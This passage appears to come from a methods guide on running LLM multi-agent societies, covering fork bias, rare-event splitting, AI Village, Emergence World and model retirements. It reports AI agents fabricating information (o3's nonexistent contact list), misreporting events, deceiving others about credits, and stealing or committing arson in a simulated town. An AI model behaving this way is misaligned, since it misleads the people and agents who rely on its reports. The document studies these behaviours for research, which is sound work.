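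The seeds for weather, illness and other events outside the conversation remain useful if each has its own generator. If everything draws from one sequence, a longer reply from Ana uses extra random numbers and changes next week's weather. Some agent software offers no control over the model's seed. Akewar and Ranjan faced this limitation and repeated their runs instead, which is the better use of effort once conversations have diverged.

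### The bias from forking at an interesting moment

Experimenters are tempted to fork when something dramatic happens. In *WhatIf*'s user study, three planners forked runs after examining what had happened and deciding to try a different response. Forking this way is good for exploring a plan but can distort an estimate.

Suppose cooperation normally varies around 70%, and the designer forks the simulation in a week when it happens to drop to 50%. Cooperation would probably recover without any intervention. If every fork includes an amnesty, the amnesty appears to have raised cooperation by 20 points. Forks without the amnesty would show that cooperation recovers either way.

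Branching from a crisis doesn't show an intervention's average effect, because a crisis isn't a typical week. If an amnesty raises cooperation by 20 points during crises and has no effect at other times, and crises take up 5% of weeks, its average effect over randomly chosen weeks is one point. To estimate the average effect, a designer should choose fork points at random. To study crises, the designer should fix a rule before the run, such as forking in the first week in which cooperation falls below 50%, and apply it to every history.

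Choosing branch points automatically raises the same issue. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests customer-service agents by having a model pick the point where a different customer reply is likely to change the agent's behaviour most. The system restores the conversation there and tries an unusual reply. With eight complete and four branched conversations per task, this method found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for 12 complete conversations. It finds weaknesses efficiently, but the failure rate among the branches doesn't estimate the rate with ordinary customers.

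Forking from moments chosen with hindsight can still show when a collapse became likely. For example, if a society collapsed at step 95, the designer can fork it without changes from steps 40, 60 and 80. If 10% of the forks from step 40 collapse, 15% from step 60 and 90% from step 80, the collapse became likely between steps 60 and 80, so an investigation should start there. These percentages come from one society that is known to have failed, so they are of little use for estimating how often societies fail in general.

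### Estimating the chance of a rare breakdown

Some breakdowns are too rare to appear in a reasonable number of runs. If cooperation collapses in one society out of 1,000, then 300 complete runs have a 74% chance of containing no collapse. Multilevel splitting deals with this by copying the runs that come closest to collapse.

Suppose a breakdown means that cooperation, averaged over ten steps, falls below 20%. The designer sets two levels on the way down, at 60% and 40%, and proceeds as follows:

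1. Run 100 societies until each one falls below 60% or reaches step 100. Ten fall below 60%, and the program saves each of them at that moment.
2. Start ten forks from each of these checkpoints and run them until they fall below 40% or reach step 100. Ten of the 100 forks fall below 40%.
3. Start ten forks from each of the new checkpoints. Ten of these 100 fall below 20%.

The estimated probability of a breakdown is the product of the probabilities at the three stages, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on how a society reached the current one, the standard error is about half the estimate. Getting the same precision by running every society from start to finish would take around 3,700 societies. A designer who doesn't know where to put a level can take the ten runs that came closest to collapse and put it at the furthest point that all ten reached.

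The copies need fresh random draws, because with fixed seeds, or at temperature zero with perfectly repeatable inference, ten forks from one checkpoint would all produce the same future. The runs in the last stage also can't go into an ordinary average with the first 100, because the method selected them for being in trouble.

Splitting works well only if the measure of closeness reflects what leads to a breakdown. A society with 90% cooperation may be close to collapse if several agents have just discovered a fraud, yet the procedure would never copy it. The estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but most repetitions would give an estimate that is too low, and a few would give one that is far too high. Adding a second warning sign to the measure, such as the number of unresolved accusations, may help.

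The societies in the last stage can also share ancestors. If the parent pointers show that all ten breakdowns descend from one of the original 100 societies, the estimate depends heavily on that one history. Repeating the whole procedure with new societies will then improve the estimate more than adding forks to the last stage.

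## Running persistent agents in real time

Persistent deployment runs agents in real time, so a year of history takes a year to collect. It also usually rules out forking, which requires a world that a program can save and restore, because the agents often have real email accounts and websites. But the designer doesn't have to invent what happened during a skipped summer or decide how a stranger would have answered an email.

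### The daily routine

At the start of a session, the harness restores each agent's files and builds a prompt from its instructions, notes and recent messages. The agent works for a set time and saves notes for later sessions. Shared workspaces, such as a group chat or a folder of documents, act as a second memory that any agent can reread and others can change. The harness should therefore save dated versions of both shared documents and private notes.

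*Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of agents that choose their own activities, records the state of the world at every tick, the full transcript of each session and the agent's memory files. On the open internet, a designer can log the transcripts and memory files, but not the state of everything the agents might encounter.

The log should record calendar time and active time separately. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) found activity on 96 of 115 days. It estimated 580 active hours when counting at most 30 minutes for any gap between two records, and 674 hours with a 60-minute limit. By either estimate, the system was active for less than a quarter of the period.

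The designer should decide before launch who may message the agents and what operators may repair. The log must include the time and reason for every intervention, including edits to prompts and tools.

Restarting an agent after a crash is harder than in a closed simulation because the harness can't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. If the harness restores the agent's memory from Tuesday's checkpoint, an email the agent sent on Wednesday stays sent, but the agent doesn't remember it. The agent might then repeat an offer or break a promise it has forgotten. Before the agent resumes, the harness should add every outside action since the checkpoint to the agent's notes.

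### AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative run by a charity, started the AI Village in early April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they can all talk in a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the operators usually set a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event or competing to sell merchandise.

The agents work only on weekdays. AI Digest's timeline shows that they ran for two hours a day at first, three from 18 July 2025 and four from 22 October. A newer version of the AI Village FAQ lists eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents.

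These changes make calendar comparisons misleading. A month had about 43 hours of activity at two hours a day and has about 173 at eight, so quarrels per month could quadruple without any change in behaviour. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of one long-serving agent, lists 2,038 active hours over 419 days, or 85 days of continuous running.

After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write a note about what to remember. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory, and the agent starts a new session with the updated memory in its prompt. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 358,414 computer actions would have produced about 9,000 notes. When the memory becomes too long, the agent rewrites it in a shorter form, which can introduce summary drift.

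Agents can also search the past by asking a question about a range of dates, which another model answers using the full chat transcript for that period. But Kozobarich reports that the agents write guides and lists of lessons and then fail to return to them. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent in a cooperation experiment could likewise break a promise because it forgot making it.

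Running the Village cost around $10,000 a month when it had over 15 agents working four hours a day. That is under $8 per agent-hour. But a year at that rate costs about $120,000 and produces one history, so ten would cost about $1.2 million.

### Coordination in the Village

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how a false belief spread among agents organising an event. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a contact list of 93 people that didn't exist. The other agents agreed, and every agent spent more than eight hours searching for the list.

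Sharing information helped in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the goal without a group chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried. But the operators also gave some Village goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group, so more communication doesn't reliably get more done.

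Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Each model usually has one instance with one accumulated memory, so its behaviour may come from the model or from what happened to that instance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded repeated interface errors in its notes and came to expect its next misclick to be a system fault too. A fresh copy might not have developed this habit.

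### The released dataset

Outside researchers can apply for access to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, with screenshots. They could use it to compare what agents promised in chat with what they did on their computers.

That comparison needs the screenshots because, according to the documentation, agents misreport events. The daily summaries are weaker evidence because the model that wrote them couldn't see the computer sessions. The dataset has a dated changelog of prompts, tools and memory procedures, which researchers should read before attributing any trend to the agents. AI Digest withholds the exact prompts, although it may release them to vetted researchers, so the public files don't show exactly what an agent knew when it made a decision.

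Researchers can use the records to settle some disagreements between published accounts, such as when viewers lost the ability to message the agents. Binksmith says viewers could do so from April to August 2025. Tekofsky says the operators closed the chat midway through the merchandise competition, which ended in July. The messages themselves are a better source for the date when comparing cooperation with and without human visitors.

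### Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World, a simulated town that runs continuously on New York time. Ten agents share more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements for a vote. They can also give credits away or steal them. Agents can propose laws, which need 70% approval to pass.

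Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds for 15 days each. Four worlds each used a single model for all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime counts below, which cover thefts, punches and arson, come from a company post by Akkil and colleagues, and the other details come from their paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
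|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. The Grok agents had all died after about four days.

The last column shows how much the results depend on which behavior is measured. Agents in the Claude world committed no crimes, but more often than agents in any other world, they begged for credits when the ledger showed they had some. One false claim sent to five agents counts as five, so the classifier's 29 deception flags in that world came from only about six episodes.

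The crime figures are also inconsistent. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 arsons to the Gemini agent Flora in one place and 56 in another.

The instructions partly encouraged conflict. According to every prompt, agents could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, but physical violence was also a crime. The Conflict Mediator agent had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". The crime counts therefore partly measure how each model resolved contradictory instructions.

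### One published run per world

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't say how many. They publish figures from one run per world that they consider representative. They report that the broad outcome was the same each time and say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They also note that they used cheaper variants instead of each company's flagship model, and never varied the population size, the roles or the length of the run.

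The ten agents in a world affect one another, so they count as one observation. A comparison of Claude with Grok therefore rests on one published world for each. This matters because identical starting conditions can lead to quite different histories. *Is this machine playing?* ran the same agent 13 times for 30 hours from the same start, and the runs differed markedly in which activities the agent took up and when.

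Suppose "several" means three, and all three Claude worlds survive while all three Grok worlds die out. If the choice of model made no difference and three of the six worlds survived, all three survivors would still come from the same model 10% of the time. With five worlds per model and five survivors, that chance falls below 1%. The survival gap may well be real, but readers need the number of runs and the outcome of each to judge it.

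### Claude agents in the mixed world

The paper reports that agents running on the same model behaved differently in the mixed world, which it calls normative drift. Its main example is Kade, a Claude agent. In the Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed world, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade intimidated Flora once and stole credits from Flora twice. The company's post says that "Claude-based agents" adopted coercive tactics, but the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

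Kade also had more opportunities to commit violations in the mixed world, where it took 4,122 actions, than in the Claude world, where it took 1,826. At the mixed-world rate of three violations per 4,122 actions, Kade would be expected to commit 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions and would have about a 26% chance of committing none. This calculation treats the three violations as independent, although they belonged to one dispute. None of the other nine agents in the Claude world committed a crime either, which makes a real difference between the worlds more likely.

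Kade may simply retaliate when provoked, and nobody burned down its home in the Claude world, so even a real difference wouldn't show that it had learned its neighbours' norms. A designer could test this by adding one scripted arsonist to a world of Claude agents. If the agents steal from the arsonist too, the behaviour doesn't require contact with other models.

Grok agents changed more, committing violations in 4.6% of actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. But they held only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of that world's 237 violations, while the third committed three. Rotating the models through the roles in repeated runs would help separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

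### Did the first week reveal the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues say that the worlds diverged within the first week and that their final character was "essentially fixed by then". This is trivially true of the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, because all their agents were already dead. Among the others, the Gemini world had more flagged violations than the mixed world both after seven days and at the end.

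The Claude world is a counterexample, because the classifier flagged nothing there during the first nine days in the log, and a one-week study would therefore have reported no deception. The mixed world also changed late. The paper suggests that its crimes levelled off because of saturation or growing restraint, but according to the company's post, they levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

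A forecast also needs testing on runs that were not used to choose it. A designer could set a rule such as "more than 100 crimes by day 7 means that crime will continue to the end", then apply it to new worlds. With only one published run of each kind, nobody can tell how often such a rule would be wrong.

### Larger public networks

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that launched in January 2026, is far larger than either project. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on their communities' norms and enforced those norms on others.

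At this scale, researchers can study rare behaviour and compare thousands of communities, but they know much less about each participant. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users in the loop. Yet *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that agents can link to human operators and work elsewhere as assistants or coding tools. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report that calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". An apparent norm could therefore come from instructions that many owners gave their agents.

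Averages can also mislead because attention on the site is very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis, recommends caution because the site is new and changing quickly.

Some platforms record human influence directly. Fan and colleagues let people steer agents in AIvilization and found that steering was associated with larger short-term changes in the agents' profiles. People chose when to steer, so they may have intervened when an agent was already changing. Assigning some steering at random would help show whether steering causes the larger changes.

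### Artifacts of running in real time

Agents don't experience the pauses between sessions. The Village ran for four hours each weekday, or 20 of the week's 168 hours. An agent's last action on Friday and its first on Monday are consecutive for the agent, but a person it emailed has had the weekend to reply. A task an agent promises to finish "in three days" may get 12 hours of work or none.

Session boundaries can also change behaviour. Kozobarich reports that when one agent announces it is finishing for the day, others do the same. If cooperation drops late in every session, the cause may be this end-of-day effect rather than a loss of trust. Changing the closing time in some weeks would show whether the drop moves with it.

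Outside events and visitors make a run hard to repeat. Emergence World gives agents live news, so a rerun in another month would contain different stories unless the designer replayed the old feed or turned it off. In the Village's early months, viewers sent the agents on random quests and sometimes trolled them. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, the agents fell for a hoax about "surging squirrel stocks" while competing to sell merchandise. Researchers can mark every outside message in the log and check whether the agents' behaviour changes just after it.

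When operators change agents' prompts during a run, the effects can be mistaken for social development. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six persistent agents on the chat service Discord. The agents' unprompted outputs became easier to tell apart between early April and mid-May. But in late April, the operators rewrote the identity descriptions in the prompts because the agents rarely acted on their own initiative. The growing difference could be due to time, the new prompt, or both. Changing the prompt for three randomly chosen agents first would have given the operators a comparison.

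AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the Village's agents, came to believe that an adversary was working through its computer. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the other agents talked it out of this belief in one afternoon. The operators had assigned them that goal, so the episode shows that agents can help a confused partner when asked, but not that they would have done so unprompted.

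Technical faults can cause lasting grievances. During a game in which agents had to identify saboteurs, an agent called Claude Code malfunctioned and the others voted it out. Kozobarich reports that an operator explained the fault the next day, but the agents let their vote stand. One of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An analyst without the operator's message could mistake the vote for a response to deception.

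Striking episodes also attract more attention than ordinary weeks. Akkil and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to rank models for deployment, but Angelo (2026) covered it in Fortune under a headline that ranked them, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Tekofsky reports how often a different kind of episode occurred. In 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, the Village's operators found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, or about one in 1,700. Researchers can limit selective reporting by deciding what to measure before the run and describing a few randomly chosen days alongside the dramatic ones.

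### From an episode to a frequency or a cause

When an event occurs in a persistent deployment, it shows that such an event is possible. The log may also show how it unfolded, for example that one agent mentioned a contact list, others agreed, and the search began. But if there is only one run and the event occurs in it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar runs in which it would occur is about 2.5% to 100%. If the event doesn't occur, the interval is 0% to about 97.5%.

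Finding the cause requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. The Village's operators made one when they repeated the games contest without a group chat. A researcher could study the contact list similarly by rebuilding, in a closed simulation, the situation just before o3 mentioned it. The researcher would run forty copies, half of them with the false claim, and could also add an agent instructed to ask for evidence to half of each set. Comparing the hours the agents lost in each version would show how much damage the claim caused and whether asking for evidence prevented it.

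The reconstruction would only be approximate, because the public dataset lacks the exact prompts and can't restore the websites as they were. It would also need the same models, and some agents have left the Village because providers shut down their models.

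## Handling model updates and retirements during a long experiment

A long study can outlast the model its agents run on. AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, whereas Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its model ID. Pilots, repeated runs and a referee's request for another condition can stretch a study over a year, even if each run takes only days. If the model changes partway through, the effect can look like social development. For example, agents may seem to have lost trust in each other when they have been switched to a more suspicious model.

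### Four ways the model can change

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version. Google's release notes show that gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An experiment that used this alias from New Year to June would have run on at least three models. Some aliases look like fixed versions. For example, gpt-5-mini points to the dated version gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*.

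When a provider retires a model version, requests for it may fail, as they do on Anthropic's own platforms according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The failure stops the run but alerts the designer to the change. Google instead reroutes some requests to another model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October. An experiment that began on the release date would have continued with a different model after 56 days, even if its harness named the exact version. On Google Cloud, however, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

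The provider can also change the serving software, settings or safeguards around a model. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API, the interface programs use to call the model. A designer who had kept the temperature at zero would have to drop the setting after moving to that version, and the agents' answers might vary more. In September, Google's ready-made Antigravity agent switched from rewriting whole files to replacing ranges of lines, and Google shut down the old version 18 days later. If an agent keeps its memory in a file, this change could affect how fast the memory drifts. A new safety filter could affect cooperation more directly if it blocked the threats agents use to retaliate.

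Finally, the operators may upgrade models on purpose. Binksmith says AI Village adds each new frontier model from a leading provider. The operators also remove agents because of how they behave. Tekofsky reports they retired o3 after it spread false information for months. Removing such agents can make a society look more truthful over time even if no remaining agent has changed.

### How much notice providers give

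OpenAI promises on its deprecations page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Specialised variants get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google lists the earliest possible shutdown dates in *Gemini deprecations* and promises advance notice, but doesn't specify a minimum period.

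| Model | Announced | Shutdown or rerouting | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
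| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None |

OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 led to a complaint on its developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice in its last five retirement announcements, although it gave about six months in some earlier ones.

Retirement plans can change quickly, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June, Google listed 16 October as the model's earliest shutdown date. On 18 September, it said it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists the deprecation notice 45 days later. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a harness kept using the old name for an agent like the Village's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model would start reading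 more than a year of that agent's notes.

Most closed simulations can finish within 60 days. Luo's simulated year took less than two days to run, and each world in Emergence World lasted 15 days. The academic agent system with a 115-day record would have outlasted every notice period in the table except GPT-5's. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 about 13 months after the date in its name, and the gap for Sonnet 4.5 is 14 months. A designer should therefore choose a model soon after its release. Anthropic helps by giving current models a date before which it won't retire them, although partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock set their own schedules.

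### AI Village's repeated fundraiser

AI Village's agents raised money for charity in April 2025 and again a year later. In AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), Tekofsky explains that the operators wanted to run the latest models for a similar number of hours. The newer models raised about a quarter as much. The figures below also draw on AI Digest's timeline and its page for the second fundraiser, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026).

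| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Length | 38 days, 66 agent hours | 23 days, 93 agent hours |
| Models | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the start | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Kimi K2.6 in the last days |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | Direct outreach | No unsolicited messages to people |
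| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Promotion | Mainly Twitter and direct outreach | Mostly aimed at other AI agents |

By the 23rd day of the first fundraiser, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already replaced three of the four starting models.

Other differences are harder to put in a table. An AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty in 2026 than in 2025, as many people already used agents at work. The 2026 agents had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they kept promoting the fundraiser on sites for agents. They also misjudged their target. In its post *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro (2026) celebrated beating the previous year's $232, but the real figure was more than eight times higher.

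Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to lower human interest, because people following the agents gave most of the money in 2025. She rejects the conclusion that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, pointing out that the newer agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. She calls the Village a field experiment that nobody can repeat exactly, partly because the first fundraiser changed the world before the second took place.

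Her explanation is plausible, since the closed chat and the ban on unsolicited messages both reduced contact with donors. But the two totals can't show how much each difference mattered, or whether the new models raised more or less than the old ones would have under the 2026 rules. The operators couldn't easily find out by then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had raised most of the 2025 money and Anthropic retired it six weeks before the second fundraiser began.

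### Memories written by another model

A persistent agent keeps its memory when its model changes. Suppose an agent named Ana promised to repair Ben's boat and decided that Cleo was unreliable, and recorded both in her notes before her model was replaced. The new model treats those notes as its own past. If Ana keeps the promise and avoids Cleo, the upgrade seems to have had no effect. If she ignores the promise, Ben sees the same Ana betraying him and may retaliate, which can start a feud that neither the old model nor the new one would have started alone.

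*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) uses the term "inherited context" for history that an old model generated and a new model continues from. The paper suggests that this history may contain the old model's mistakes and may lead the new model to copy the old one's reasoning patterns or ways of using tools. It measures this copying by comparing how a model behaves with an inherited history and with a history it generated itself.

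Memory can outweigh other parts of a prompt. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents but kept their personas in place, then ran them for another 24 hours. Each agent behaved like the one whose memories it had received. All 88 passages the agents wrote before acting were closer in wording to the memory donor's passages than to those of an unaltered copy of the same agent. The experiment swapped memories between personas, not models, so it doesn't show how a new model would treat inherited memories.

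Notes can also lose the reasons behind their conclusions. Kozobarich describes how, after repeated summaries, only a conclusion remains and the next agent treats it as settled. In the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were talking in circles. When it later compressed its memory, it described the list as a way to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". A successor would have inherited that alarming description without learning that the agents had just been repeating themselves.

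A designer can separate the effects of the model and its notes by varying the two independently. Goyal and Ray (2026) do this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, where one model writes the memory and another reads it. They use 48 artificial histories, two small open-weight models and four memory formats, including summaries and unedited text. In a cooperation experiment, the old and new models could each write notes from the same raw log, and each could then face the same decision with each set of notes.

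Suppose the old model lends Ben the boat in 80% of calls when it reads its own notes, while the new model lends it in 78% of calls when it reads the old model's notes and 55% when it reads its own. A comparison just after the upgrade would show a drop of two percentage points, but the drop could grow to 25 points as new notes replaced the old ones. An experimenter might mistake this delayed change for a slow loss of trust.

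How new notes are written also matters. *RPMem* (2026) tested a memory system that stores history as numbers and uses a trained rule to decide what to keep. The study swapped the model halfway through each history but kept the old model's rule to the end. Accuracy was 85.4% after a move from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion one, compared with 91.4% when the new model's rule had handled the whole history. For the reverse move, the figures were 76.0% and 86.0%. These gaps combine the effects of memories stored before the swap and of keeping the old rule after it.

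Giving the new model an empty memory removes only part of this problem. The Village usually introduces a new model as a new agent, but the newcomer still reads the group chat and shared documents. Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser and, by Tekofsky's account, quickly picked up the group's habits of spamming agent message boards and then waiting. In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, the software developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes five model changes in three weeks and concludes that his project's continuity came from the people and conventions around the agents.

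### Fixed versions and archived weights

The simplest precaution is to request a dated model version and record the model name returned with each response. The harness should also fix the API version and check for shutdown dates, which OpenAI publishes in machine-readable form. These steps do not prevent a retirement, and a fixed name did not protect users of Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

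A designer who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as compatible hardware exists. However, the designer has to provide the computers, and the best closed models can't be downloaded. The designer should archive the weights, the serving program, its settings and a few prompts with their expected answers. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer the models publicly again at some point. It acknowledges that, for now, researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies.

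### Probe decisions

Probe decisions are saved prompts that the designer sends to the model on a schedule to check whether its behaviour has changed. Each probe contains the full situation, including the agent's memories, so the society's later history can't affect the answer. The designer discards the answers, and the agents never see them.

For example, a designer could save 20 decisions, five each from quiet periods, betrayals, apologies and final rounds. Asking for each decision 50 times a week gives 1,000 answers. If the model cooperates about 70% of the time, the difference between two weeks' cooperation rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a shift of six points would usually be detectable. With 3,000-token prompts, the weekly input costs 60 cents at GPT-5.6 Luna's price.

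The designer should also compare each group of decisions separately, because a model that becomes harsher after betrayals and more forgiving after apologies could have the same overall cooperation rate as before. Refusals should be counted separately too, since they may indicate a new safety filter. Weekly tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the designer should repeat the probes before acting on an unexpected result.

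Probes, which repeat a fixed set of prompts, can help explain a change in a model's output when everyday use can't. Meiklejohn noticed that a model he had relied on for two months had started returning half-finished work. The model, the serving software or the difficulty of his tasks could have changed. Different answers to a fixed set of prompts would have pointed to the model or the software. But probes test single decisions, so they may miss a small change that matters only after agents have interacted for months.

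### Overlapping the old and new models

When a new model replaces the old one all at once, the designer can't tell its effect from changes that were already under way. An overlap period, in which both models run at the same time in comparable societies, helps separate the two.

| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 72% | 66% | |
| New model | | 62% | 56% |

The cooperation rate fell 16 points between March, when the old model was running, and May, when the new one was. In April, when both models ran under the same conditions, the new model's rate was 4 points lower. The old model's rate fell 6 points from March to April, and the new model's fell another 6 from April to May. The model change therefore accounts for 4 of the 16 points and the time trend for 12. This assumes that the difference between the models would have stayed at 4 points in May, which a longer overlap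 could test.

Estimating the April difference also requires enough societies. If ten separate societies run on each model and cooperation varies between societies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, too large to detect a 4-point effect. Forking ten checkpoints and running each under both models removes differences in the societies' histories from the comparison. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

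All of these forks start with memories written by the old model, so they measure the effect of an upgrade in an existing society. To learn how a society built by the new model would behave, the designer needs some runs that use that model from the start.

The overlap should last until the new model's notes make up most of its memory. If each prompt contains the last ten weekly notes, six of them come from the old model after a four-week overlap. Replacing all ten takes 70 days, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum retirement notice. For agents that run in real time, the overlap should therefore begin when a suitable successor becomes available, without waiting for the notice.

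### Replacing agents gradually

Staggered replacement is useful when running two full societies costs too much. With ten agents, the designer could change the model of two randomly chosen agents each week for five weeks. Agents still on the old model show how behaviour is changing over time, and each weekly change provides another comparison. The Village also replaced three of its first four models on different days, but the operators chose which ones to replace, so the comparison isn't random.

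The agents also affect one another. If Ana, on the new model, breaks a promise and Ben, still on the old one, retaliates, cooperation falls for both. Comparing them might then show almost no difference between the models, even though the upgrade caused the whole decline. The society also contains a mix of models during the changeover, and some agents in Emergence World behaved differently in a mixed world.

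Designers can avoid most of this problem by switching whole societies to the new model at different times. With ten separate societies, for example, two can switch each month while the remaining ones stay on the old model. The last two lose their comparison group when they switch, so the designer might keep them on the old model for as long as the provider allows. Any surrogate needs refitting at each switch.

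### Freezing the model or keeping it current

A frozen model makes results from the first and last months comparable, but it may be out of use by the time the study appears. If the runs take six months and review takes another nine, the provider will probably have retired a closed model that was new at the start. Other researchers then can't repeat the experiment. They can if it used an archived open-weight model, although that model may differ from the systems people use by then.

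Regular model updates keep the agents close to current practice, but each one interrupts the series of measurements. Whether to update or freeze the model depends on the research question. A study of whether lost memories make agents seem forgiving can use a frozen model, because it compares conditions within the same system. A study of how far companies can trust their current agents to keep agreements needs newer models, with a period of overlap between the old and new models at every change.

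If the budget allows, a designer could keep a few societies on an archived model as a reference and update the rest. If cooperation falls in the updated societies but stays level in the reference ones, the updates are a likely cause. An experiment can also study the effects of model changes directly. Meiklejohn sometimes changed models only because his credits had run out, so an agreement between real agents may have to last through several model changes on each side.

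## Testing a shortcut against full-fidelity runs

Halving the step or auditing skipped decisions can expose a faulty shortcut, but to measure how much the shortcut changes the final result, a designer has to run the same societies with and without it. The designer also has to choose the measures for comparing the runs before seeing the results, because someone who has seen both sets can usually find some measure on which they agree.

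### Setting the tolerance first

Before any runs, the designer chooses the observable and the largest error that would not change the conclusion. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what smallest difference would still support one's theory. If a researcher expects an amnesty to raise cooperation by 20 points and would count a gain of 10 as a success, an error of 5 points in the gain would probably leave the conclusion intact, but an error of 12 could reverse it. The observable should also pass the behaviour-free screen, because a relationship that random agents reproduce will appear under almost any shortcut.

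The tolerance has to apply to the quantity in the claim. If a shortcut lowers cooperation by 7 points both with and without the amnesty, both rates are wrong but the difference between them, which is the amnesty's effect, is still correct. If it lowers cooperation by 7 points only in the societies without an amnesty, it adds 7 points to the apparent effect. A designer who tests the shortcut in only one condition can't tell these cases apart.

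*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* proposes an audit card on which researchers record in advance what they will vary and what results would let the claim stand. The possible verdicts include "inconclusive", which is the right verdict for many small comparisons. The paper recommends light checks for exploratory work, stronger checks for claims about mechanisms, and the strongest for policy advice.

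### Measuring the noise floor

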